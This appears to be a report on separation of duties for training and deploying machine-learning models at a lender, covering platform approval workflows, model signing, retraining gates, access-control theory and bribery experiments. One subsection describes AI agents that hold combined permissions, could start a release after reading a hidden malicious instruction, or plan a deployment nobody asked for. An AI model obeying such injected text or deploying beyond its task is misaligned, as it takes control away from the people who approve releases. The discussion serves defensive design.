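DataRobot, a commercial platform for building and running models, similarly prevents the same account from both creating and approving a deployment in its *Model deployment approval workflow*. Approval affects new deployments differently from changes to existing ones.

In DataRobot, a new deployment awaiting approval is flagged "NEEDS APPROVAL" but can still make predictions. DataRobot recommends that users contact an administrator before relying on it. After approval, the platform adds the word "APPROVED" to the data returned with each prediction. The lender could program its application system to reject any prediction without that mark. Otherwise, the lender depends on its staff to notice the flag and wait for approval.

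DataRobot applies a change to an existing deployment, such as replacing its model, only after approval. The lender's monthly retrain would normally be such a change, so an approval policy covering it would block the new version until a reviewer agreed. A data scientist could still create a separate deployment with the new model, but this wouldn't affect applicants unless someone also redirected the application system to that deployment.

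Dataiku, a competing platform, offers a stricter sign-off. In the older version described in Dataiku's *Sign-off Scenario*, several reviewers can comment on a model version, but only the final approver can approve it. If the approver rejects or abandons the model version, it cannot be deployed. Reviewers and the final approver can delegate their tasks, so an organisation would want a rule against delegating the final decision to the model's author.

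An administrator can also set DataRobot's approval policies to send reminders when nobody responds to a request, and then to take an automatic action after a set period. DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* gives the example of cancelling a model replacement that nobody has reviewed within seven days. The alternative, according to *Approval Workflows*, is automatic approval. If the administrator sets no automatic action, the request stays open.

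Automatic approval defeats the purpose of requiring review. The person requesting a change can choose to have it applied as soon as it is approved, so with both settings on, a new model would go live unreviewed if its reviewers were busy or on holiday. Automatic cancellation is much safer for a new version, though it could delay an urgent fix. An administrator should check a policy's automatic action before deleting the policy, because deleting it makes DataRobot apply that action to every deployment still waiting under it.

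A policy can also miss changes it was meant to cover. Administrators can limit it to certain groups of users, or to deployments above a certain level of importance, but the person who creates a deployment chooses its importance. If the lender required approval only for deployments above "Low", a data scientist could avoid review by choosing "Low" at the start. Applying the policy to every level would prevent this.

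In DataRobot, a requester can edit a change after submitting it, which could leave an old approval attached to a different change. To prevent this common problem with approvals, the platform numbers the versions of each request and ties every review to the version the reviewer saw.

### A pipeline that alone may deploy

A release pipeline is an automated series of steps that tests a model and puts it into use. If only the pipeline's service account can change the live system, nobody can deploy by hand, and every release goes through the same tests and leaves the same records. Shukla requires this in production.

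Access permissions enforce the separation of duties, but anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions can use it to deploy a model. At the lender, a data scientist with no production rights might be able to edit the file that sets which model the pipeline loads. The lender therefore needs to have a second person review changes to that file, as it would for other important code.

GitHub can restrict deployments to certain branches, which are parallel copies of the code. The lender could allow deployments only from its main branch and require a review before anyone changes that branch. GitHub also has a "Protected branches only" option, but if nobody has set up protection for any branch, every branch can deploy.

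A data scientist might also bypass the separation by borrowing another role's permissions. In SageMaker, the person starting a training job selects the role it runs under and needs AWS's PassRole permission to pass that role to the job. A data scientist who could pass the deployer's role could put deployment commands in the training code and have the job run them. The right to update an endpoint would not appear in the data scientist's own list of permissions. An administrator can prevent this by limiting which roles each person may pass.

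A single pipeline that both retrains and deploys models would bring back the overlapping permissions, so the lender could use two. The training pipeline would write candidate models to the registry and have no endpoint permissions. The deployment pipeline would read approved versions from the registry and have no access to training data or training jobs.

### Signed model files

Signing controls which files the live system will load, while the other mechanisms control who can ask for a deployment. Signing therefore offers some protection if an attacker or a dishonest employee gets into the storage that holds model files between training and deployment.

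*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing tool calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, another program recalculates the hashes and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If a file or the list has changed, the check fails.

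One signature can cover weights, configuration files and data sets. If the lender kept its approval cut-off in a signed configuration file, nobody could lower the cut-off without a new signature, even if the model was not retrained.

Long-lived private keys are troublesome to protect, so Google (2025) recommends a set of tools called Sigstore. Sigstore uses a short-lived token to connect each signature to the identity of a person or program, and records the signature in a public log. The verifying program then checks that the signature came from a particular signer. IBM, for example, publishes instructions for confirming that its Granite language models were signed under IBM's identity. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025.

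Most of this effort targets models that pass between organisations. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) generally doesn't deploy it. In those cases the two duties are already separate, and a signature protects the handover. Inside a company like the lender, a signature helps keep the duties apart only if the right party signs.

If the training pipeline signs every model it produces, a valid signature shows only that the model came from that pipeline. The pipeline would also sign a model trained on corrupted loan records. Google acknowledges that its guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Signing could protect the lender more if the approver signed each model after reviewing it and the live system loaded only models with the approver's signature. Then, even if the training account wrote an unapproved model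 to storage, the live system would not load it.

A model's signature stays valid after the model goes out of date. Someone who can choose among signed versions could redeploy an old one with a known fault, unless the live system also checks that the version is current.

Signing a model does nothing unless a program checks the signature, and Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* notes that the basic tools leave this to the user. It introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. Before a program that uses a model starts, the add-on checks the model's signature and blocks the program if the check fails.

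When Kubernetes creates a program, the add-on checks it only if it carries a particular label. Whoever writes the program's settings can leave the label out, and the model will load unchecked. The lender would need a further rule that blocks unlabelled programs in production. Sigstore describes the add-on as an alpha version, so a bank would be wise to test it before relying on it.

An approver can't judge a retrained model's weights by reading them, so a record of how the model was made (its provenance) may be more useful than proof that the weights haven't changed. The OpenSSF format can include provenance, but in June 2025 the project was still working on standard entries for training data sources, hardware and similar details. In the meantime, the lender could sign the training data together with the model, which would show which data the training pipeline submitted for signing but would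 not prove that the training run had used them.

### Scheduled retraining

A lender that retrains its model monthly can have a person approve each version, but one that retrains nightly probably can't if it wants the person to look carefully. It approves the procedure in advance instead, much as the FDA does with plans for changing medical devices. A reviewer examines the data sources, the training code, the tests and the rule for choosing between the old and new models, and a program then applies that rule to each version.

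In SageMaker, a condition step in the pipeline can apply the approval rule. The pipeline trains a challenger model, measures its performance and sets its approval status according to the result, and that status can then trigger deployment. Because approval depends on this test, the company has to design it as carefully as it would choose a human approver.

Suppose the lender accepts a challenger if its AUC on recent loans is no more than 0.005 below the champion's:

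AUC(challenger) ≥ AUC(champion) − 0.005

The small allowance is reasonable because scores vary by chance. But each challenger that passes becomes the new champion, so small declines can add up. If every monthly version scored 0.005 lower than the last, each would pass, but the score would fall by 0.06 in a year, for example from 0.70 to 0.64. The lender can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum score or comparing each challenger with an older reference model.

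Corrupted data are harder to deal with. An error like the broken payments feed may affect both the loans used for training and the recent loans used for testing. The challenger has learned the error and the champion hasn't, so the challenger could well score higher on those recent loans, and the gate would then replace a good model with a bad one. A set of older loans, checked by hand and stored where the retraining job can't change them, would help reveal the problem.

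The lender should also test for changes that an overall score hides. It could stop the release and alert a reviewer if more than 4 per cent of decisions changed, or if the share of applicants approved moved by more than 2 percentage points. These limits are illustrative, and the lender would need to set its own from its history. If they are too tight, reviewers will get so many alerts that they start approving releases without looking.

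Repeated attempts can also weaken a test, because training is partly random and a poor procedure may occasionally produce a version that passes. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing, 20 attempts would give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The lender could limit the number of attempts, or at least show the approver how many there were.

The separation depends on who can edit the tests. If the data scientists who write the training code can also lower the pass mark, they can approve their own models by changing one number. In SageMaker, the right to update a pipeline is separate from the right to start one. An administrator can also restrict an account to starting one version of a pipeline, so the monthly job could run only the version that a reviewer had approved. The lender still has to protect the test data, the code that calculates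 the scores, and any pass mark that the person starting the pipeline can enter as a setting.

Some pipelines pause until an outside system or a person responds. SageMaker has a separate permission to mark such a paused step as successful. An account with both this permission and the right to start training could approve its own training runs, so the lender should treat this permission as an approval right.

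### Emergency releases and rollback

Sometimes a model fails at night, when the approver is asleep. If an organisation doesn't plan for this, its engineers will probably keep spare passwords. Shukla suggests two kinds of emergency access.

The milder kind is temporary elevation. An engineer requests extra rights in production and gives a reason, a manager and the data owner approve, and the rights expire after a set time. Other people are still involved, but they approve the engineer's access and may not see the change the engineer then makes.

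The other kind is a break-glass account, which has powerful access and is used by staff only when normal access fails. Shukla recommends storing its credentials in a vault, monitoring it strictly and holding a review after each incident. The account may also be exempt from some of the usual sign-in checks so that it works when they are broken, which makes it more valuable to a thief. Because the review comes after the change, the live system runs an unreviewed change for a few hours. A company can limit the harm by making the change expire unless somebody approves it the next day.

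Rollback is usually safer than an emergency release, because it brings back a version that has already been approved and used. In AWS's project templates, changing the live version from Approved to Rejected starts a deployment of the most recent version that is still approved. The lender could allow its night staff only to set versions to Rejected, so that they could withdraw a bad model but not introduce a new one.

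Rolling back to the most recent approved version has its own risks. If nobody has cleaned up the registry, that version may be one that the lender tested but never used, or one too old for the current application form. A nervous engineer could also reject several versions in a row and end up with last year's model. Regularly retiring old versions and practising the rollback in advance would help.

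Strict approval rules can delay a rollback. On DataRobot, going back to the previous model means replacing the current one, so a policy covering all replacements would presumably make the night staff wait for a reviewer. An organisation has to decide in advance whether to risk a hasty rollback or a slow one.

### What a small team can do

A company with two data scientists can't staff three roles, but each can approve the other's releases. Someone other than a data scientist can also be the approver. On GitHub, a reviewer only needs permission to read the code, so a lender's credit officer could approve releases without being able to change anything. The credit officer may not understand the training code, but could look at a list of applicants whose decisions would change and ask why.

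Cost can be an obstacle. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, required reviewers are available only for public repositories on the Free, Pro and Team plans. A small lender is unlikely to publish its credit model's code, so it would need the Enterprise plan or another tool to require reviews. With Pro or Team, it could still keep its production key in a protected environment and limit which branches can use the key.

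Someone who works alone has no independent approver. AWS advises against relying on one person for machine-learning work, but this sensible advice doesn't much help a founder with no staff. Using separate accounts for training and deployment would at least limit what a thief could do with one stolen password. Automated tests and a trial on a few per cent of applications would catch some errors.

GitHub's wait timer, which has the same plan restrictions as required reviewers, can also delay a deployment for up to 30 days. Even one day would let the founder look at the new model again after a break, and an alert sent that day would give a business partner a chance to object. The founder could still release a bad model by ignoring the alert or turning off the timer, so these measures reduce mistakes more than they prevent abuse.

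## What separation guarantees, and what is lost when one account holds both rights

A founder who works alone holds every right needed to release a model, and no permission setting can change that. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to specify what a second person adds and how an organisation can tell whether it really has one.

### From two keys to two people

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the idea "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, an observation they credited to Roger Needham. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reprints the passage. The lender's dangers fit this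 list fairly well. A broken payments feed is an accident, a thief often gets a password by deception, and a data scientist who favours a friend commits a breach of trust.

David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business software in 1987, using the example of a company that buys goods. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri used the same example in 2007 in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. The steps are placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming that the goods have arrived, and authorising payment. Software can make sure that the invoice matches the order, but it can't check whether the goods are in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted different people to perform the steps, so that their work would show whether the records matched the physical world.

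The same reasoning applies to retrained models. An approver who only reads the test scores relies on the same loan records as the automated tests, so they add much less than an approver who checks a few loans against bank statements.

Clark and Wilson also wanted to bar anyone who certifies a program from running it. For scheduled retraining, this would mean that whoever approves the pipeline can't start it. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) noted that the Clark-Wilson model did not record who had certified what, so an administrator had to remember the rule and enforce it by hand.

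Simon and Zurko collected the versions of separation then in use. Suppose that Ana and Ben both train models at the lender.

| Version | Rule | What Ana may do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may ever hold both roles | Train models, but never deploy one |
| Simple dynamic | People may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | Train the March model, switch roles and deploy it |
| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same item | Train the March model and deploy the April one, which Ben trained |
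| Operational | People may hold several roles if these do not add up to the whole task | Hold some of the rights a release needs, but not all |
| History-based | Nobody may perform every step of the task on the same item | Work on the March release if someone else performs at least one step |

Simon and Zurko considered the static version too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in two roles. Nash and Poland had made a similar point using the example of a product that protected financial transactions. Each day a manager chose officers from two separate groups, and every transaction needed an officer from each. The product was widely used and enforced a sensible policy, but it did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

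The simple dynamic version barely separates duties. Li and colleagues point out that a user can sign in with one role, do half the task, sign out, then sign in with the other role and finish it. They argue that this rule really serves least privilege, since it limits what a user can do at any one moment. Yet it is one of only two kinds of constraint in the US standard for role-based access, where it appears under the name "dynamic separation of duty". An administrator who turns on a feature with that name may get this weak rule instead of the two-person rule.

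### The condition

Li and colleagues define separation as a property of who holds which permissions. A task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the policy is that at least k people must take part. The policy is met if, for every group of k − 1 people,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

Here perms(u) means all the permissions that person u has through any role. The condition means that no group of fewer than k people together holds every permission the task needs. Ten years earlier, Kuhn had stated the condition for k = 2 in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. In that case, no single person may hold all the permissions.

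Releasing a model at the lender takes four permissions, and three people share them.

| Person | Role | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trainer | Train, register |
| Ben | Approver | Approve |
| Chloe | Deployer | Deploy |

Nobody has all four, so the condition holds for k = 2. It also holds for k = 3, because all three people have to take part. Ana and Ben can't deploy, Ana and Chloe can't approve, and Ben and Chloe have no model to release.

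One such rule may not be enough. If the lender also let Ana approve models, she would have three of the four permissions, and the condition for k = 2 would still hold because only Chloe could deploy. But Ana would be approving her own work, and Chloe might know nothing about the model. The lender also needs a rule that nobody may hold both "train" and "approve". Li and colleagues also combine two rules in the purchasing example, requiring at least three people to share the four steps and forbidding anyone to both order goods and authorise payment.

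The list of permissions must also match what the platform enforces. On Amazon's SageMaker, an account with the endpoint permissions can deploy a version that the approver rejected. If the lender left that route open, someone with only training and deployment rights could complete a release without violating the four-permission condition. The lender therefore has to check every set of permissions that allows a release, not only the set in its official procedure.

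Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but this is often false on cloud platforms. If setting a model's status to Approved starts an automated release, anyone who can approve a model can also deploy it, so Ben alone has two of the four permissions.

If the permissions are listed correctly and the system enforces them, the condition guarantees that at least k people take part in every release, but not that any of them understands the model or looks at it carefully. Wang and Li extended the theory to cover the qualifications a task requires of people as well as their number. The lender could then require that any group able to release a model include someone trained in credit risk.

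### Checking the condition

For k = 2, checking is easy. A program lists each person's permissions and looks for anyone who has all the permissions the task requires. With 1,000 employees, that takes 1,000 comparisons. For k = 3, the program has to check every pair of employees, of which there are 499,500. For k = 6, it has to check every group of five, and there are about 8.25 trillion of those.

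Better methods can skip many groups, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once someone names the offending group, but no known method is always fast at proving that no such group exists. Their proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether a small number of sets can together contain every item on a list. If the items are permissions and each set holds one user's permissions, a small cover is exactly a group of users that breaks the rule.

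This result matters little for most retraining rules, because they require two people and the running time grows steeply only with k. The lender can therefore easily check its real assignments after every change.

Most organisations nonetheless use a substitute, a static rule that makes two roles, such as Trainer and Approver, mutually exclusive. The test is fast because it checks one user's roles at a time, however many people the policy requires. It can also run before anyone gets the second role. Role exclusion is the basic mechanism in midPoint, an identity-management product. According to Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, midPoint can either block a conflicting assignment or send it for extra approval.

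Li and colleagues warn against treating exclusive roles as a goal in themselves. Whether they keep duties apart depends on what each role contains. If one role contains all four permissions, no exclusion rule can separate them. Deciding whether a set of rules is sufficient is also coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two people and every rule covers just two roles. So in the two-person case, it can be hard to prove that the rules will prevent anyone from releasing a model alone in the future, even though it is easy to check who could do so now.

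For a small task, the proof is still manageable. A person who has all four permissions needs at most four roles to get them, so a lender with 50 roles would test at most 50⁴, or 6.25 million, choices of roles, which a laptop can do quickly. Li and colleagues also show how to translate larger cases into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well. Tan and Ray (2025) report less encouraging results for a newer access-control model in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*. Their algorithm is usually far better than trying every possibility, but realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes brought it close to its worst case.

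### How one person ends up with all four permissions

When Ben goes on holiday, the lender creates a role called Release Cover, which contains "approve" and "deploy", and gives it to Ana. She now has all four permissions. The rule that Trainer and Approver are mutually exclusive does not prevent this, because Ana never gets the Approver role. Kuhn described this kind of problem in 1997. His remedy, complete exclusion, forbids placing a permission from an exclusive role in any other role. It would have blocked Release Cover, but the lender would have had to arrange cover another way, for example by giving Chloe the Approver role until Ben came back. Chloe would then hold two permissions, and two people instead of three could release a model.

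Many companies give technical staff one account for ordinary work and another for administrative work. If Ana's first account can train and register and her second can approve and deploy, a check of each account will pass even though Ana has all four permissions. Simon and Zurko would group all the accounts that belong to one person and apply the rule to the group. This requires an accurate list of who owns which account, which can be hard to maintain after a few years of staff changes. A gate that blocks self-approval by comparing account names fails in the same way, because Ana can request from one account and approve from the other.

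**A shared service account.** The lender's monthly job might sign in with an account that has all four permissions. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can all read its password, each of them effectively has those permissions too, even though the permissions on their own accounts haven't changed. So does anyone who can change the job's code without review. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, roughly what this report calls an account, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", and call a principal that several people use a protection group. If one of the three uses the shared account to make an unreviewed release, the log records the release but not which of them made it.

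**An administrator who can grant roles.** Suppose Chloe also manages the access system. A check on Monday finds that she can only deploy. On Tuesday she gives herself the other two roles, trains and releases a model, and removes the roles. A check on Wednesday finds nothing wrong. An exclusion rule would stop her only if she could neither edit the rule nor create a second account. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) observed that many access-control models trust administrators, and that violations become possible once complete trust is impractical. The cautious approach is to treat the right to grant a permission as equivalent to the permission, or to require a second person to approve every grant.

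The condition can fail when someone changes jobs, even if no one ever holds too many permissions at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the right to place orders, gains the right to authorise payments and then authorises the payment for his own order. At the lender, Ana might move to the approval team while her last model is still waiting for review. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished tasks before taking a permission away, or keeping a history of who did what.

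### An AI agent that acts for a user

If Ana gives an AI agent the job of preparing the monthly model, the agent needs some of her permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an employee's assistant that inherits the employee's rights to documents. If Ana's agent inherits her rights, it can only train and register models. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly defines a grant as part of the user's own authority. Ana and her agent count as one party under the condition.

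Organisations often give an agent its own account, which helps with logging and follows NIST's recommendation for automated processes. But if Ana's agent requests a deployment and Ana approves it, a gate that only checks whether the two accounts differ will let the release through, just as it would if Ana had made the request from a second login. *Overlaying Governance* calls for systems that can tell an agent from a user and trace the chain of delegation behind a request. A gate with that information could reject approval by anyone in the chain.

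One agent can also work for several people. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all connect the same assistant to their accounts, it has all four permissions, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads might be enough to start a release. Zhou and Zhang note that agents running on the same model can have separate identities and permissions, so the lender could give each person a separate agent. A release would then require more than one agent again, but a weakness in the shared model could still affect all of them at once.

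Agents also make old, unused permissions more dangerous. A data scientist with permission to deploy models may for years have waited for a colleague to review each one, out of habit or courtesy. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), the agent's plan, not its user, determines which accesses it requests. An agent told to "get the new model working" could well include deployment in its plan.

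Commercial agents typically ask the user for confirmation before risky steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Zhou and Zhang's definition of an approval covers confirmation by either the user or a designated reviewer. Only the reviewer's confirmation satisfies separation of duties, because a user who confirms their agent's release is effectively approving their own work.

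*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tighter limits. An agent that delegates a task may pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, and "meta-permissions" limit what it may grant to others. Ana's agent could then give a helper the right to train but never the right to deploy. Zhou and Zhang also describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. This is close to history-based separation. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides requests one at a time. If the history ended with the session, an agent could presumably train in one session and deploy in the next, as a person can under the simple dynamic rule.

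### What roles on Azure and Vertex AI contain

The ready-made roles on cloud platforms show how easily both rights end up in one account. Microsoft's *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces* describes a built-in role, AzureML Data Scientist, that can do everything in a workspace except create or delete computing resources and modify the workspace itself. It also gives sample definitions for custom roles. Read literally, the definitions grant these rights:

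| Role | Start training runs | Register models and change their stage | Deploy to managed online endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureML Data Scientist (built in) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data Scientist Custom (sample) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data Scientist Restricted Custom (sample) | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLFlow Data Scientist Custom (sample) | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLOps Custom (sample for service accounts) | Yes | No | No |
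| Workspace Admin Custom (sample) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can assign roles |

Microsoft says the role in the second row can't "deploy production endpoints", but its definition allows every write operation in the workspace apart from listed exceptions. Those exceptions cover two older routes, deployment to a Kubernetes cluster and publishing a pipeline endpoint. They don't include managed online endpoints, which have their own permission, so the role can still deploy them. An administrator who trusted the description would wrongly think the two duties were separate.

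The restricted version lists what it allows instead of what it forbids. It does not include permission to create or change an online endpoint, so data scientists cannot deploy by any of these routes. This is a safer way to write a role because any new kind of endpoint that Microsoft adds is forbidden until an administrator lists it.

Even under the restricted role, a data scientist who can register a model can also label it as ready for production, because a single Azure permission covers creating a model version, editing its description and moving the model from one stage to another. If the lender's release pipeline deployed whatever had that label, the restricted role would in effect include deployment. Of the six sample roles, the one for service accounts separates retraining from deployment most cleanly, because it can start runs of a published pipeline but can't change registered models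 or endpoints.

As on AWS, permissions from different roles add up. Microsoft warns that an operation excluded by one role may still be available if a second role allows it.

Some access is indirect. Readers of a workspace can't change anything in it, but they can see the credentials for its data stores and might be able to use them to alter training data, depending on what the credentials allow. Microsoft also suggests managing access through security groups, whose owners can add and remove members without having a role in the workspace. An owner could presumably join the group and receive its permissions, so a list of current role holders would leave out people who could quickly give themselves a role.

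Azure also illustrates the difference between least privilege and separation of duties. Each workspace has its own service account. For workspaces created since 19 November 2024, Microsoft gives this account the Azure AI Administrator role instead of the broader Contributor role. The change follows least privilege, but the new role still includes every operation on machine-learning workspaces, so the account can both train and deploy.

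Google's Vertex AI has similar overlaps. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* lists the permissions in each predefined role. The administrator role gives full access, so an account with it can create training jobs, upload models, deploy them to an endpoint and change who has access to that endpoint.

A less obvious case is the role for the custom code service agent, an account that Google Cloud uses to run a customer's own code on the customer's behalf. This role also includes permission to create training jobs, upload models and deploy them. A training job that runs under this account could therefore deploy its own result, as with a borrowed role on SageMaker. The role also includes permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts, so the code might be able to act as another account.

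Google Cloud warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than users need, and recommends custom ones. Kuhn proved that a system with any mutually exclusive roles can't have a "root" role that contains all the others. A company that declares training and deployment to be exclusive but keeps an all-powerful administrator role therefore has a contradictory policy. Many companies will accept the contradiction, limit the role to a very few people and monitor what they do.

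### Seven threats and three set-ups

The lender could assign the rights to train and deploy models in three ways. It could separate them, so that no person or account holds both and someone other than the trainer approves each release. It could let each data scientist train and deploy but require a colleague to approve every release. Or it could let data scientists train, deploy and approve their own releases, and only log their actions. The comparison assumes that the approval gate works and that the data scientists can't alter the logs.

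| Threat | Rights separated | Rights joined, self-approval blocked | Rights joined, logging only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Approver may catch it before release | Colleague may catch it before release | Goes live; log helps staff find and undo it |
| Rogue insider | Needs an accomplice or must deceive the approver | The same, unless the insider can bypass the gate | Can act alone; log points to the account |
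| One stolen login | Gives the thief part of the process | Gives the thief everything except approval | Gives the thief everything; log points to the victim |
| Collusion | Defeats the control if the partners hold the right roles | Any two colleagues can defeat it | No accomplice needed |
| Poisoned data | Not blocked; approver's tests may reveal it | Not blocked; colleague's tests may reveal it | Not blocked; the run looks normal in the log |
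| Harmful change that was approved | Goes live | Goes live | Goes live with no approval at all |
| Prompt change | Blocked only if prompts need the same approval | Blocked only if the gate covers prompts | Goes live; recorded if prompt edits are logged |

The weakness of logging, whatever the threat, is that it records an action without holding it for review. If the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and someone reads the log once a week, a bad model could score about 2,300 applicants before anyone noticed. At the 2.9 per cent churn measured in the credit-card data, about 67 of them would get a different answer. Reading the log daily would reduce the 2,300 to about 330. The lender can reconsider the people it wrongly refused, but it will struggle to recover money lent to a fraudster.

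Logs deter some misuse, because an employee who expects to be caught may not try it. They don't deter someone who doesn't know they are making a mistake, and they hardly deter a thief using another person's name.

The first two set-ups protect about equally well against an honest mistake, because in both somebody other than the author looks at the model. Whether the author could also have deployed it makes little difference. Experiments would be needed to find out how often the second person notices the mistake. Separation has a small extra advantage if Ana types a command in the wrong window, because her account can't change the live model.

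The difference is larger for a rogue insider. If one account holds both rights, the approval gate is the only barrier, and an insider who gets around it has full control. An administrator might have left a bypass enabled, or the gate might cover one kind of endpoint but not another, as with the exceptions in Azure's sample role. If the rights are separated, an insider who gets past the gate still lacks the deployment right. If logging is the only control, the insider can release the model immediately, and whether anyone catches it depends on who reads the log and when.

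If the lender has separated the rights, a thief with Ana's password can train a bad model but must get Ben to approve it. A thief with Chloe's password can only choose among approved versions, although redeploying an old, faulty one would do some damage. If Ana's account holds both rights but a colleague must approve each release, the thief can prepare the whole release but still needs that approval, and the colleague may well ask Ana about a request she never made. If releases are only logged, the thief can finish the job alone, and the log will attribute the release to Ana. Two stolen logins can defeat either separation or the approval requirement.

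Two people who collude can defeat any rule that requires two people, whereas logging alone lets a dishonest employee act without a partner. The number of pairs who could collude depends on how rights are divided. Suppose the lender has six staff. If four can train and the other two approve and deploy, eight pairs can release a bad model together. If all six have every right and need only a colleague's approval, 15 pairs can. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the participants at random, so that conspirators succeed only by chance. If one of five eligible approvers is an accomplice, that chance is one in five. Requiring three people, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, also makes a conspiracy harder.

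Poisoned data, meaning training data that someone has altered to change the model, gets around all three set-ups. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes eleven kinds of access an attacker might have, and treats access to raw data separately from access to the pipeline. Someone who can edit loan records needs none of the four permissions. Ana trains on the altered records, Ben approves a model that appears to work, and Chloe deploys it, all in good faith. The formal condition counts everyone who takes part, including those who don't know what they are helping with. An approver might detect the poisoning by using a set of hand-checked loans. With logging only, nobody checks the model, and the record of the training run will be identical to an ordinary month's, so logs of edits to the loan records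 would be more useful.

Separation does not stop a harmful change that the approver reviews and accepts, for instance because the harm affects a group of applicants that the tests did not cover. The model then goes live under either of the stronger set-ups, but the lender has a record of who approved it and on what evidence, which should help it improve the tests. With logging alone, no approval is required, so the same model reaches applicants without anyone having had the chance to object.

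Separating the right to retrain a model from the right to deploy it does not prevent prompt changes, which involve no training and, on many systems, don't require permission to deploy a model. The lender can address this by storing prompts with the code and requiring the same approval for changes to either, which works whether or not one account holds both rights. If the lender only logs prompt edits, a bad prompt will still go live, as a bad retrained model would, but the log will be more useful because a reviewer can read the changed sentence and often see what went wrong.

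## Experiments on whether a second person catches a bad change

When Ana retrains the lender's model and Ben has to approve it, Ben protects applicants only if he is honest and can recognise a bad model. Economists have used bribery games to test how honest people are when they decide jointly. Software researchers have planted faults in code, and more recently in language models, and counted how many reviewers found. None of these experiments involved routine retraining of a credit model, so some care is needed in applying their results to the lender.

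### Two officials and a bribe

Requiring two people to approve a decision is often called the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it as a measure against corruption with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or keep it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's losses came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds.

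A single official decided in half of the sessions, and two officials decided together in the rest. If the two disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the deal.

A veto ought to reduce corruption. If a lone official goes through with a deal with probability p, and two officials decide independently, the probability that both agree to it is

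p × p = p²

Lone officials completed 25 per cent of the possible deals, so pairs should have completed about 6 per cent. Pairs actually completed 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they had to split it. Bribes were somewhat larger when officials had to split them, but for most bribes above 5 units, pairs also delivered the favour more often than lone officials offered the same amount. Schikora analysed the officials' messages and concluded that wanting to earn more crowded out concern for the public.

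Both officials in this game knew exactly what the deal was, both received money, and nobody could catch them. The result is therefore evidence about collusion, as when Ana and Ben both stand to gain from passing a friend's application. It doesn't show whether an honest Ben would overlook a fault, because the officials didn't have to detect anything. The result does weaken the argument that a fraudster will struggle to find an accomplice, since two people who talk to each other don't act independently.

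The few later experiments had mixed results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which joint decisions increased corruption and one in which they reduced it. These results are reason to doubt that joint approval prevents corruption, but there are too few of them to conclude that it usually makes corruption worse.

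Keeping the same partners may be part of the problem. In an earlier bribery game, Abbink (2004) found that rotating officials, so that bribers kept meeting new ones, reduced bribery. This supports Clark and Wilson's advice to choose participants at random, which the lender could follow if it had several qualified approvers.

Checking can also make people trust an approver less. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked participants to report their own performance on a task, which gave them a chance to cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. A second study found this effect when the cheating was collaborative, rather than at the leader's expense. In a team of three, Ben may well feel that a careful review of Ana's model looks like an accusation.

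### Reviewers and planted security flaws

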